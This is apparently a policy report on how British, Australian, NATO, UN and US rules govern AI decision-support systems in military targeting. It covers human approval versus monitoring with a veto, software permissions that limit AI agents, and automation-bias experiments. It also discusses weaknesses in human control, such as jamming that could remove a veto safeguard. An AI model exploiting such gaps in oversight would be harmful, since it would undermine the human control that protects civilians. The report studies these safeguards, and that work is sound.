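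Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, describe the ministry's guidance on ethics as detailed. The legal passages in JSP 936 are brief, however, and mostly direct staff to a lawyer at the start of a project and again whenever relevant. The directive leaves the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution to other documents. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no new edition appears to be public.

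### Australia's policy and its critics

The Australian policy of March 2026 covers all AI that the department and the armed forces use, whether for fighting or office work, from initial research until the system is retired. It explicitly includes frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The main exception is the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that has its own ethical framework.

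The department requires staff to use AI lawfully, follow five principles much like the British ones, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. These controls include testing, reviews after incidents and reporting. The responsible official decides how closely a person supervises a system, choosing what the department calls a control model to suit the technology. The department's examples of these models range from direct human oversight to machines that team up with other machines. So the policy does not itself require a person to approve each target, although the law and the rules of engagement may.

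The policy is most precise about the Accountable Officer, the one identifiable official who answers for a system at each stage of its life. When the system moves to a new stage, for example from purchase into service, the department requires a written record of the handover. The outgoing officer must first document and accept the system's risks and limitations and explain them to the successor. Delegating a task does not shift the accountability, and nobody can transfer it to a machine.

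An investigator could therefore find out who was in charge of the software when it misjudged the warehouse, and what that person knew about its weaknesses. But the department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who acquire and look after equipment. The commander who approved the strike would probably be someone else. The policy makes all officials, including the commander, accountable for their own contributions, but it doesn't describe what a careful commander would have done.

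The outside bodies that can examine the department include parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the defence intelligence agencies, an independent inspector-general. This outside scrutiny is an advantage over a purely internal system because some of these bodies publish their findings or question officials in public. However, their remits are very wide, and nothing in the policy requires them to look at how commanders use AI to choose targets. The department's own AI centre is also supposed to develop ways of monitoring compliance.

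An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, illustrates the main criticism with a scene in which a commander asks whether they are working to an ally's standard or their own, and finds no procedure for settling it. At 2.47 in the morning, the commander receives a recommendation to strike, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally built the model, and its intelligence staff spent sixteen hours assembling the evidence. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer to give advice.

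The author, who claims to have "been in the room", accepts the policy's principles but argues that the department has not yet turned them into an operational standard. The article proposes a three-dimensional grid covering the phase of targeting, the pace of the operation, and how much the AI does, from supporting a decision to recommending a strike to carrying it out. Doctrine writers would then write a procedure for each cell. The article also suggests drills that units could try immediately. In one, an operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.

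This criticism seems right about the policy, which tells personnel to exercise "informed judgement and care" but sets no minimum check. However, a department-wide policy on AI may not be the right place for such a check. The author would put it in the forces' doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict, which is under review. Until that review ends, Australian commanders have only a general principle and any procedure their unit has written. In the warehouse case, the drill might have prompted a useful question about the old database entry, provided the software attached a warning to it.

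*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that the rules have not kept up with Australia's investment in military AI. The government plans to invest about A$425 billion in military capability by 2035–36, much of it in networks and command systems that rely on AI. The commentary recommends points at which a system must wait for human review, decision support that others can audit, and a clear statement of what AI may not decide. It suggests, in support of the first recommendation, that NATO's principles contain similar oversight requirements, but those principles include no such review points.

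Others worry that the policy already requires too much. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* supports proportionate controls, but doubts that traceability and accountability duties will work well for some of the newest systems used in electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals. The objection is weaker for an AI-DSS that helps plan strikes, because staff can normally record the source of each piece of information in a target folder. It would be stronger if a target appeared and vanished within a minute.

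### NATO's principles and the problem of shared tools

NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the five that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, with lawfulness added as a separate item. They apply to every type of AI application, so they cover AI-DSS. The allies agreed that "clear human responsibility shall apply" but did not specify whose.

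NATO described the principles as a baseline for its members, some of which already had their own, and said they do not replace any national or international obligation. They are a commitment among governments. An ally that fielded a poorly tested targeting tool would break that commitment, but the principles include no penalty or complaint procedure.

NATO kept all six principles in its revised AI strategy of 2024 and promised more practical help, such as standards, assessment templates and a network of test centres. Much of this work falls to the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO set up to help put the principles into practice. According to JSP 936, in 2024 the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard would help most in checking compliance, because an assessor could test a system against it. Progress looks uneven, and McDermid,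 writing for the NATO Association of Canada, points out that the alliance still has no overarching standard for monitoring how well its members reduce bias in military AI.

NATO (2026) announced that its own version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. When officers from several countries use the same system, the alliance has to settle whose rules apply. The American standard for weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the British standard for all AI is "meaningful human control". The Cove's article describes the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related, because all three are based on the same law of armed conflict. It adds that Australian commanders in a coalition tend in practice to follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

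The British directive requires the responsible RAISO to be satisfied that AI from another country meets British policy before British forces use it. The RAISO can delegate this task. The ministry also says it will always apply the British legal and ethical framework to AI that it uses abroad. The directive does not explain what happens if an ally refuses to share test results or training data. The Australian policy applies to tools supplied by an ally because Australian forces use them, but it has no specific rule for them.

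Other governments have published texts with a different purpose. Human Rights Watch lists France's 2019 report on AI in defence and Canada's 2024 military AI strategy among national visions for adopting the technology. As NATO members, both countries also accept the six principles. In one relevant public statement, China, like the United States, affirmed that humans will keep the final decision in nuclear command and control, according to The Strategist's commentary on Australian governance. That commitment does not cover conventional targeting, such as the use of an AI-DSS to rank warehouses.

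### The Political Declaration, REAIM and the United Nations

The Political Declaration comes closest to a common international standard for advisory software, because it explicitly counts decision-support systems as military AI capabilities. EX2's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible AI* summarised it as calling on states to keep their use of AI consistent with international humanitarian law and to train the people who use it. The declaration also calls for senior officials to oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. But it is not legally binding, and it created no body to check states' progress.

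Participants at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in 2023, issued a Call to Action, and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action. The Dutch government also used the first summit to launch a global commission of experts on responsible military AI, with a think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), as its secretariat. By the 2026 summit, discussion had moved to standards, governance mechanisms and how to apply principles in operations, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*. The Australian critics describe the same problems from inside one army.

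The Paris Declaration of 2025 came out of an AI summit in the city. It concerns human control in "AI enabled weapon systems", so it has much the same limit as Directive 3000.09.

The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, in December 2024, and the Secretary-General published a report on the subject in June 2025. The Assembly then adopted resolution 80/58 in December 2025, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 that were open to campaigners and other outside experts as well as governments. Neither the resolutions nor the exchanges create binding duties for states, but every state has a seat in the Assembly, including those that did not endorse the American declaration or the REAIM documents.

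Human Rights Watch credits these efforts with raising awareness but objects to their abstract language of "responsibility". It says this language can make existing legal duties look like voluntary good behaviour and can hide where states need new rules. The criticism is persuasive for a phrase like "appropriate care", which adds nothing to a commander's legal duty to verify a target.

Still, at least one government has turned voluntary international commitments into instructions for its staff. The Australian department wrote that its policy implements the country's commitments under both REAIM documents and the Political Declaration, and the policy's provisions on Accountable Officers and written handovers are more concrete than anything those texts require. The international texts also lack the operational standard, which may be partly why Australia could implement them without writing one.

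### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and to promote the law of armed conflict, sent the Secretary-General a submission on military AI in April 2025. It has long argued that software may inform the legal judgements behind an attack but that people must make them. On this view, an AI-DSS may count the buildings around the warehouse and estimate how far a blast would reach, but a person must decide whether the likely harm to the clinic is acceptable. The ICRC's study of customary law treats precautions in attack as binding on every state, including those that have not joined Additional Protocol I.

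Human Rights Watch goes much further. Together with Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations that it helped to found, it wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also wants militaries to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force and how this affects civilians. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions:

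- The systems do not use unreliable data, or data that someone gathered in breach of human rights.
- People keep meaningful control, which includes working at a speed and scale that they can mentally cope with.
- Decisions about life and death are deliberate and informed, and are not automated in all but name.
- Every system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Human Rights Watch asks governments to explain in their own doctrine how they will continue to protect civilians when they use AI. It also asks them to develop common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and post-attack review, and to give victims a way to seek redress.

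The condition on explainability conflicts with JSP 936. The British ministry would accept a system whose individual outputs nobody can explain, if testing showed that it worked well enough. Human Rights Watch thinks that testing gives only a partial picture, because results from simulations or from one war may not hold in another, and that an operator who cannot question an output cannot apply the law to it. Overall test results are the only way to learn how often a system errs, and an explanation can be plausible and wrong. But the duty to verify applies to each target, so good overall results do not satisfy it. Whether the software can explain its ranking matters much less when people can confirm from other evidence that the warehouse holds ammunition than when the ranking is most of what they have.

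Human Rights Watch also argues that a party "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" that it later offers as an excuse. This applies to every fast AI-DSS, because the law requires "feasible" precautions and what is feasible depends partly on how much time there is. If US commanders chose the pace of the Iran campaign because software made it possible, then by this argument they could not defend a failure to check the date of a database entry by saying they had no time.

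A commander might reply that the enemy sets the pace, for example when its crews are about to launch missiles. That is a good answer for the missiles but a poor one for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. The two kinds of pressure often come together, since a headquarters busy with launchers has fewer people left to check warehouses. A rule that distinguished them would need evidence of why staff had so little time.

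The moratorium's scope depends heavily on what "basis" means. If it covers any target that AI helped nominate, the moratorium would stop much of what Maven does in targeting. If it covers only targets for which nobody checked the output against other evidence, many militaries would say they already comply. The condition that decisions must not be automated in practice suggests that Human Rights Watch wants the broader meaning, at least until the safeguards exist. Governments that have just made these systems central to their plans are unlikely to agree to that. They would give up less by meeting the request for transparency, and their answers would help show whether the rest is necessary.

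### Do advisory systems need their own international process?

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS) have no comparable forum. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) set out three options. States could add AI-DSS to the existing efforts on autonomous weapons, start a new process for them, or take no special approach.

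One argument for adding AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons is that both technologies can misidentify a target, and both raise the question of how far people may rely on a machine to meet their legal duties. Blanchard and Bruun also found that the line between the two can blur, depending on how forces use them. If an AI-DSS sends coordinates straight to an armed drone and the human approval takes two seconds, a treaty that covered only the drone would be easy to avoid. The diplomats and lawyers in the existing talks have also spent years on human control and accountability, and small delegations may not have the staff for another set of meetings.

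The case for a separate process begins with how AI-DSS differ from autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon operates during an attack, whereas an AI-DSS can influence the choice and ranking of targets and the damage estimate long before. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a warehouse for an ammunition store can attack it at once, but the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if people act on it. The important rules for an AI-DSS are therefore about how people check its advice and what they do when they are tired or rushed, which rules on the behaviour of weapons would not settle. Blanchard and Bruun add that AI-DSS raise issues under other bodies of law, such as human rights law, and some that the weapons talks have hardly explored.

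There is also a procedural argument against adding AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons. A convention on weapons is an awkward place to regulate software that cannot fire. The UN's expert group has also mostly avoided treating AI as an essential part of an autonomous weapon, since a weapon can select and attack targets without it, whereas an AI-DSS would be in scope only because it uses AI. Adding it could reopen definitions the group spent years discussing and slow the talks on weapons themselves.

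Without a special approach, AI-DSS would be left to the broader discussions on military AI, such as REAIM and the exchanges in Geneva. This would avoid a new dispute about definitions, and it suits a technology that armed forces also use for logistics and maintenance. However, the general texts would have to cover payroll programs as well as target lists. Human Rights Watch warned before the June exchanges that "AI in the military domain" covers very different applications and that states should deal first with those that endanger civilians most. It already makes separate demands for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on AI in targeting decisions.

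Blanchard and Bruun concluded that the similarities and differences could justify any of the options, and that the choice would depend on what governments and institutions were willing to take on. They recommended that states consider a dedicated process, learn from the work on autonomous weapons, and fund research on the gaps. Their comparison supports separate treatment more strongly than their conclusion suggests. In the warehouse example, rules for autonomous weapons would cover only the last step, and only if the weapon chose its own target. They would not cover the bad database entry, the ranking or the hurried approval, which all come earlier.

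States could address targeting software separately without a separate treaty. They could give it its own agenda item in the discussions that the General Assembly has started, and begin with a common list of what a military should test, record and disclose. Compliance would be harder to verify than it usually is in arms control, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from the ruins of a warehouse whether software nominated it as a target. Other states would have to rely on the records that each military keeps about itself.

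## How do the rules separate a recommendation from an authorisation?

Published American rules separate recommendation from authorisation mainly by assigning them to different people. The rules give the decision to strike to a person with engagement authority and call for checks by other staff, including lawyers, though commanders have wide discretion over how thorough those checks are. Restrictions on the software, such as labels on machine-generated content or limits on the orders a tool can send, are harder to find. In April 2026 the department approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine that may change the human role, but it has not released the text.

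### Which American texts apply

The main text is Joint Publication 3-60, the joint doctrine on targeting. The public can read only the 2018 edition. An Air Force instruction lists a newer edition dated 20 September 2024, and another revision followed in April 2026. So if a press quotation from the 2026 text differs from the 2018 edition, the change may date from 2024.

The Joint Chiefs have also softened their description of doctrine. A notice in their *Joint Electronic Library* describes joint doctrine since January 2019 as "official advice" and the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations". A commander who skipped a step in the doctrine might have to justify it, but would not necessarily have disobeyed an order.

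Instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are binding. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) summarises the May 2016 edition of CJCSI 3370.01B, the instruction on target development standards. That edition was 230 pages long and covered the Defense Department and the armed services, but not the CIA's lethal operations. A newer edition may have replaced it.

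The most recent binding text is U.S. Air Force Instruction 14-417, *Support to Unit Level Targeting*, dated 8 June 2026. It covers targeting staff in wings and squadrons, who mostly work with targets that a higher headquarters has already chosen. It never mentions AI, so the staff's duties are the same whether a person or a program produced the material they use.

The Air Force also released a new edition of its targeting doctrine, AFDP 3-60, on 1 May 2026. According to a summary in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), it clarifies how targets move through the air tasking cycle and treats dynamic targeting as a process, not a type of mission. The summary does not mention AI, although the summary of the service's new doctrine on weapons of mass destruction does. The June instruction still lists the previous edition of AFDP 3-60, from November 2021, and the 2024 edition of the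 joint doctrine. Staff who follow its references would therefore be reading older guidance than the latest their service and the Joint Chiefs have approved.

### A named engagement authority

If no identifiable person has to approve a strike, a target could pass from a list to an aircraft while everyone assumed somebody else had agreed. Under the 2018 joint doctrine, the commander's guidance names anyone who may validate targets or approve the target list in the commander's place. An earlier edition of the U.S. Air Force doctrine calls targeting "a command function requiring commander oversight and involvement".

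AFI 14-417 protects this person's decision from later changes. Suppose headquarters approved a large bomb for the hypothetical warehouse, and a targeteer (a targeting specialist) at the wing finds that a smaller one would do the job with less risk to the clinic. Under paragraph 3.1.1.3, the wing's targeteers must ensure that the change goes to "the target engagement authority for validation prior to mission execution". Neither the targeteer nor the software can make the swap without that validation, even though the swap looks safer. But the paragraph covers only changes to the weapons solution. If the targeteer learned that families had moved into the building, the duty to act on that would come from the law of war.

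Officials often describe responsibility more loosely than this. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN that Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". A department official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That excludes the software, but it could mean anyone from the analyst who opened the warehouse's folder to the secretary. A named engagement authority is more useful because investigators know whom to ask first.

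### Validation by someone other than the nominator

Under the 2016 target development standards, the warehouse is a valid target only if what it does for the enemy is "tied to commander's objectives" and attacking it meets the requirements of the law of war. Someone therefore has to establish that the building stores ammunition, that the commander wants to disrupt the enemy's ammunition supply, and that a strike would be lawful. The warehouse's ninth place in the software's ranking does not establish any of these. Aftergood noted that the Joint Chiefs warned in bold type that careless target development could damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies.

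The standards require validation, but that alone doesn't mean the validator must be a different person from the nominator. The 2018 joint doctrine assigns validation to a board or similar body, which usually ensures that they are different people. Its members may still all be reading the folder that the nominator put together.

AFI 14-417 adds another check, by people in a different organisation. Paragraph 3.1.1.2 requires unit analysts to evaluate the work of combatant commands and air operations centres, and to validate the location data and the choice of weapon for their own aircraft. Paragraph 3.1.1.5 describes a further review of assigned targets, where staff check how the crew will use the weapon and whether the target fits the commander's objectives. For the warehouse, these checks could catch a wrong coordinate or an unsuitable bomb. They are less likely to reveal that the building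 is empty, because the wing is mostly checking whether its aircraft can carry out the task properly.

According to Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, Eli Talbert has proposed a stricter division in which the analyst who finds a target could not also be the commander who authorises the attack. Large headquarters already work roughly like this in deliberate targeting. The proposal would matter more in dynamic targeting, where a small team might both find a target and have authority to attack it.

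An AI-DSS also makes it less clear who the nominator is. If the software proposes the warehouse and an analyst forwards it after a quick look, the analyst could count as the nominator or as the first independent check. Treating the analyst as the nominator would be safer, because someone else would then have to validate the target.

Automation may also remove some chances to notice a mistake. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, described how Maven can identify a possible target and move it into a workflow for military leaders. Lyngaas quotes him as saying that people previously moved detections by hand among "about eight or nine systems". Each transfer put the target in front of a person, though nobody designed the transfers as safeguards. A headquarters that removes them may need to replace them with one or two deliberate checks.

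### Independent corroboration

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. It does not set a minimum number of sources. In the 2018 joint doctrine, the formal way to get a second opinion is to ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which is optional. So published rules require verification but leave the commander to judge how much corroboration is enough.

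The three sources behind the warehouse's nomination corroborate one another only if they are independent. If the software classed the trucks as military partly because the database listed the site as a depot, the satellite images and the database are closer to one source than two. An analyst could test this by examining the images without the database entry.

The number of data feeds is therefore a poor measure of corroboration, since feeds that all repeat the same outdated entry would add no evidence. Maven takes in more than 179 feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarised. She reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is declining as the process speeds up.

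Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators of the Minab school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. Lyngaas adds that commanders or their advisers have to know where their information comes from. A commander who knew the database entry was four years old and had newer evidence of ammunition would have a much stronger case that the reliance was reasonable than one who knew only that the software had merged three sources.

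The rules on collateral damage estimates specify who may produce an estimate more exactly than they specify the evidence it needs. Under paragraph 4.3.1 of AFI 14-417, an analyst must complete academic and practical training in an accredited programme and pass a comprehensive evaluation before qualifying to produce estimates. The qualification does not expire, but analysts must keep up the practice their major command requires. A trained analyst should therefore be able to question a program's estimate for the clinic, but the training requirement does not oblige the analyst to calculate a separate one.

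### Separate legal advice

Advice on whether a strike is lawful comes from someone whose job is not to find targets. Under the 2018 joint doctrine, a military lawyer reviews the target and the forces assigned to it, and the earlier U.S. Air Force edition describes judge advocates as supplying expertise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I also requires parties to the protocol to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". The United States is not a party, and the article does not require a lawyer to approve each strike.

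A lawyer who thinks the risk to the clinic is excessive can say so, and a sensible commander would listen, but the doctrine gives the lawyer no veto. This leaves authorisation with the commander. It also means that the safeguard depends on whether anyone asks the lawyer and on what information the target folder contains at that point.

AFI 14-417 does not give lawyers a separate step. If the wing changes the bomb for the warehouse after the lawyer has reviewed the plan, the change goes to the engagement authority under paragraph 3.1.1.3, who may or may not consult the lawyer again. A smaller bomb usually raises fewer legal problems, but one with a different fuse might throw fragments further towards the clinic.

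### Labels, recorded reasons and software permissions

AFI 14-417 contains none of these three devices, which deal most directly with AI. Other instructions may contain them, including some that the public cannot read.

The British directive, JSP 936, requires labels, but their benefit depends on where they go. A single label on the warehouse's folder would show the commander only that software had played some part. A label on each item could show that a person had found the database entry, one program had identified the trucks, and another had written the summary linking them.

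One of Talbert's proposals, Wondrasek reports, is to hide the AI's confidence score from analysts until they have recorded an initial judgement. This is compatible with a label, since an analyst could know that software had nominated the warehouse without seeing the score. Showing the score first and then asking for an independent opinion would be a mistake. One of the draft drills on The Cove has an operator read the score aloud just before the commander decides. The two ideas could work together if analysts judged the evidence without the score and the commander then heard both their judgement and the score. Both are proposals, and no published rule requires American staff to follow them.

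Talbert would also require a one-sentence rationale. For the warehouse, a useful one might be "Crews unloaded rocket crates on Tuesday; depot entry disregarded as too old." A rationale such as "High-priority target according to the system" would show that the person had only repeated the recommendation. The sentence would take a few seconds to write, so the requirement is practical even in dynamic targeting. But if staff let the software draft it, it would no longer be evidence that anyone had thought about the target. AFI 14-417 requires units to keep the records they generate under it but does not require the engagement authority to write down reasons. A later section covers what else a log should contain.

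Software permissions work differently because they do not depend on anyone's attention. An administrator could let the AI-DSS add the warehouse to the nomination list but block it from creating a strike order. Only the engagement authority's account could release the order, which the software could then format and send to the unit. These permissions would not stop a tired officer from approving a bad target.

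Separating recommendation from authorisation matters more as the department adopts AI agents, which carry out several steps without a person starting each one. Tucker (2026) describes one such tool, meant to suggest targets almost at once, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, and concerns remain about how the military governs such agents. An agent that could open folders, request surveillance and write orders would need separate permission for each, because a mistake in writing an order is far more dangerous than a mistake in opening a folder.

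The department may yet have to adopt such a rule. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) says the update of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June is supposed to make AI respect operational authorities and the chain of command. Members of Congress also want rules for AI used in strike planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, described the aim as "some kind of governance" for decision-support systems. Neither Trump's order nor the proposals in Congress is a rule about which account may release a strike order.

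### The April 2026 revision of joint doctrine

On 25 June 2026 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that the department had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine, as quoted by Wondrasek, describes today's "human in the loop" systems evolving into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The aim is to "increase the tempo of operations". The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them.

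According to Amoussou, the Joint Staff replied that the revision followed several years of work, drew on lessons from operations and took account of progress in AI. The reply explains why the doctrine changed but not what "initiates actions" means. A defence official separately told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still make decisions on the use of force.

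That assurance still allows a big change. A system could detect the trucks, send a drone for a closer look, open a target folder and draft the strike order before a person did anything. It would have initiated all four actions without selecting and striking a target by itself.

The two published accounts also differ on what the phrase means. Amoussou writes that AI could start certain steps of the targeting process under human supervision, whereas Wondrasek describes commanders who monitor AI-initiated strikes and can veto them. Amoussou's reading is safer because the quoted words mention neither strikes nor a veto, though Wondrasek's could still be right if other parts of the doctrine support it.

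Because the text is unreleased, outsiders do not know:

- which actions the software may start, and whether they include an attack;
- whether the person monitoring can stop an action, and how long that person has;
- whether the drafters were describing systems in use or ones they expect later;
- whether the doctrine treats some targets, such as those near a hospital, differently.

The revised doctrine, which has not been released, cannot override Directive 3000.09. The directive would probably still apply if software and a drone together attacked the warehouse without further human input. But for an AI-DSS that only starts the earlier steps, the doctrine may be the most specific guidance.

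The targeting doctrine may be unclassified even though the department has decided not to release it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Joint Staff had kept a new doctrine on space operations within the department, although the document was unclassified and had no other marking that would prevent its release. Only people with a department access card can see the full list of joint doctrine. Officials may therefore be withholding the targeting doctrine for ordinary administrative reasons, and could perhaps release it without much risk.

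The idea of monitoring also predates the revision. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the department's AI chief, told a government symposium in February 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. In the newspaper's paraphrase, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from "human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions". The Joint Chiefs have put a version of this idea into their targeting doctrine, which may be new.

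### Approval in advance and monitoring with a veto

The difference between the two arrangements is easiest to see when someone fails to act. Suppose a colonel at the air headquarters holds engagement authority for the warehouse.

The AI-DSS nominates the warehouse at ten in the morning, under rules that require approval in advance. Analysts check the evidence, a board validates the target, a lawyer gives advice, and the folder reaches the colonel at two. If the colonel approves the target, staff send an order to an aircrew. If the colonel rejects it, asks for newer images or leaves to deal with something else, nobody attacks the warehouse.

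Under monitoring with a veto, the system could match the warehouse with an armed drone and send a monitor a message at two o'clock that the drone will attack in two minutes. To stop it, the monitor has to see the message, open the folder, notice the problem with the database entry and press a button. If the monitor is busy with another alert, the drone attacks. This resembles the operator-supervised weapons that Directive 3000.09 classes as autonomous. The quotations from the 2026 doctrine don't show that US forces use an AI-DSS in this way.

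| | Approval in advance | Monitoring with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the strike? | The colonel, by approving it | The software, under settings that someone chose earlier |
| Who must act to stop it? | Nobody before approval; afterwards, the colonel or the crew | The monitor, within two minutes |
| What does silence mean? | No strike before approval; afterwards, the strike goes ahead | The strike goes ahead |
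| What if communications fail before a decision? | No strike, unless the crew have authority of their own | It depends on the design; the strike may go ahead |

Even after the colonel approves an attack, someone still has to monitor the target. If displaced families enter the warehouse at three, the crew will attack unless they or someone else notices and intervenes. The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack therefore matters whether a person approves attacks in advance or only monitors them. The advantage of advance approval is that a person has at least decided on this particular target first.

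The last row of the table is a realistic concern. According to the earlier U.S. Air Force doctrine, enemies will probably be able to disrupt American communications, and airmen at all levels should be comfortable making decisions when cut off from their superiors. Under a rule requiring approval, that could mean delegating authority to the crew, while under a veto rule the designers would have to decide whether a drone that loses contact waits or attacks. If it attacks, an enemy could accidentally remove the human safeguard by jamming the link.

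The case for a veto is that people can also die while a strike waits for approval. If enemy crews are about to launch missiles at a town, a colonel who does not answer the phone leaves the town unprotected. Michael Kurilla, who led US forces in the Middle East before Cooper, said that his command could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports. One person approving all of them without sleeping would have less than a minute and a half for each. A veto would not give the monitor more time, but it would let strikes go ahead on targets the monitor never gets to. A commander might reasonably accept that for missiles about to launch, but there is little reason to treat silence as consent to a strike on the warehouse.

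In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) contend that by the time an AI prompts a person to approve or veto a particular strike, it is "already far too late". They have a point, because the software has already selected the sixty candidates to show and ranked the warehouse ninth. This is a good reason to add human decisions earlier in the process, but a weaker reason to drop the last one, since the colonel can still refuse to strike. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, which sets out a model with a similar name to theirs, would give AI more latitude in sorting intelligence but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets.

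Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects to the language of "loops" because it implies that a person watches continuously. With many weapons, the human decision comes before launch, when a commander authorises the use of force. On that view, the person monitoring the weapon is less important than the person who decided, for example, that the system could attack ammunition stores in a certain area on a certain afternoon. That decision covers a category of targets. It is not an authorisation in the sense of a decision to attack a particular target, because nobody has yet decided that a given warehouse is an ammunition store.

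*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, argues that responsibility must rest on a judgement the commander actually makes. It recommends identifying the choices commanders can make at human speed and with enough information. For the warehouse, the commander could choose the area, the time limit, the kinds of building that are off limits and the evidence required. Those choices would be more meaningful than a two-minute veto the monitor had no time to use. But the commander could make them and still require approval for each building.

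The absence of a veto is also harder to interpret afterwards than an approval. If the drone hits the wrong building, the monitor's silence could mean that the monitor agreed, saw the alert and ran out of time, or was looking at another screen. The military could fix this by requiring the monitor to confirm each target before the drone attacks, but that would be approval in advance.

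## Does a required human approval catch the machine's errors?

Requiring a person to approve each target catches some of the software's errors, but nobody has published how many it catches in real operations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Experiments with military participants have mostly found less blind trust in machines than critics feared. But those participants could often check the answer and did not have hundreds of other targets waiting.

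People can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Automation bias means accepting the advice without enough independent checking, while algorithm aversion means rejecting it despite good reasons to trust it. Both may have cost lives. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and crews had a habit of relying on the automated settings. Three people died. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system, an example used by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

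### An early experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's study, published in 2024, was an early large-scale attempt to measure automation bias in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per round. In most rounds they answered, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

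Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. People with some background in AI relied most on AI advice, with an estimated 25 percent chance of switching, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

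Switching was sometimes the right choice, because some of the advice was correct. The task also differs from targeting because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing the hypothetical warehouse sees the software's answer first.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Their main comparison used the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. In these rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

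Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate how often wrong advice led people to switch, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, the estimated rate was 8.3 percent for cadets, or about one in twelve, and 18.2 percent for the public.

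Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 44 percent of trials for cadets and 45 percent for the public. Since the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, cadets probably rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Some may have done so out of confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of the AI.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right.

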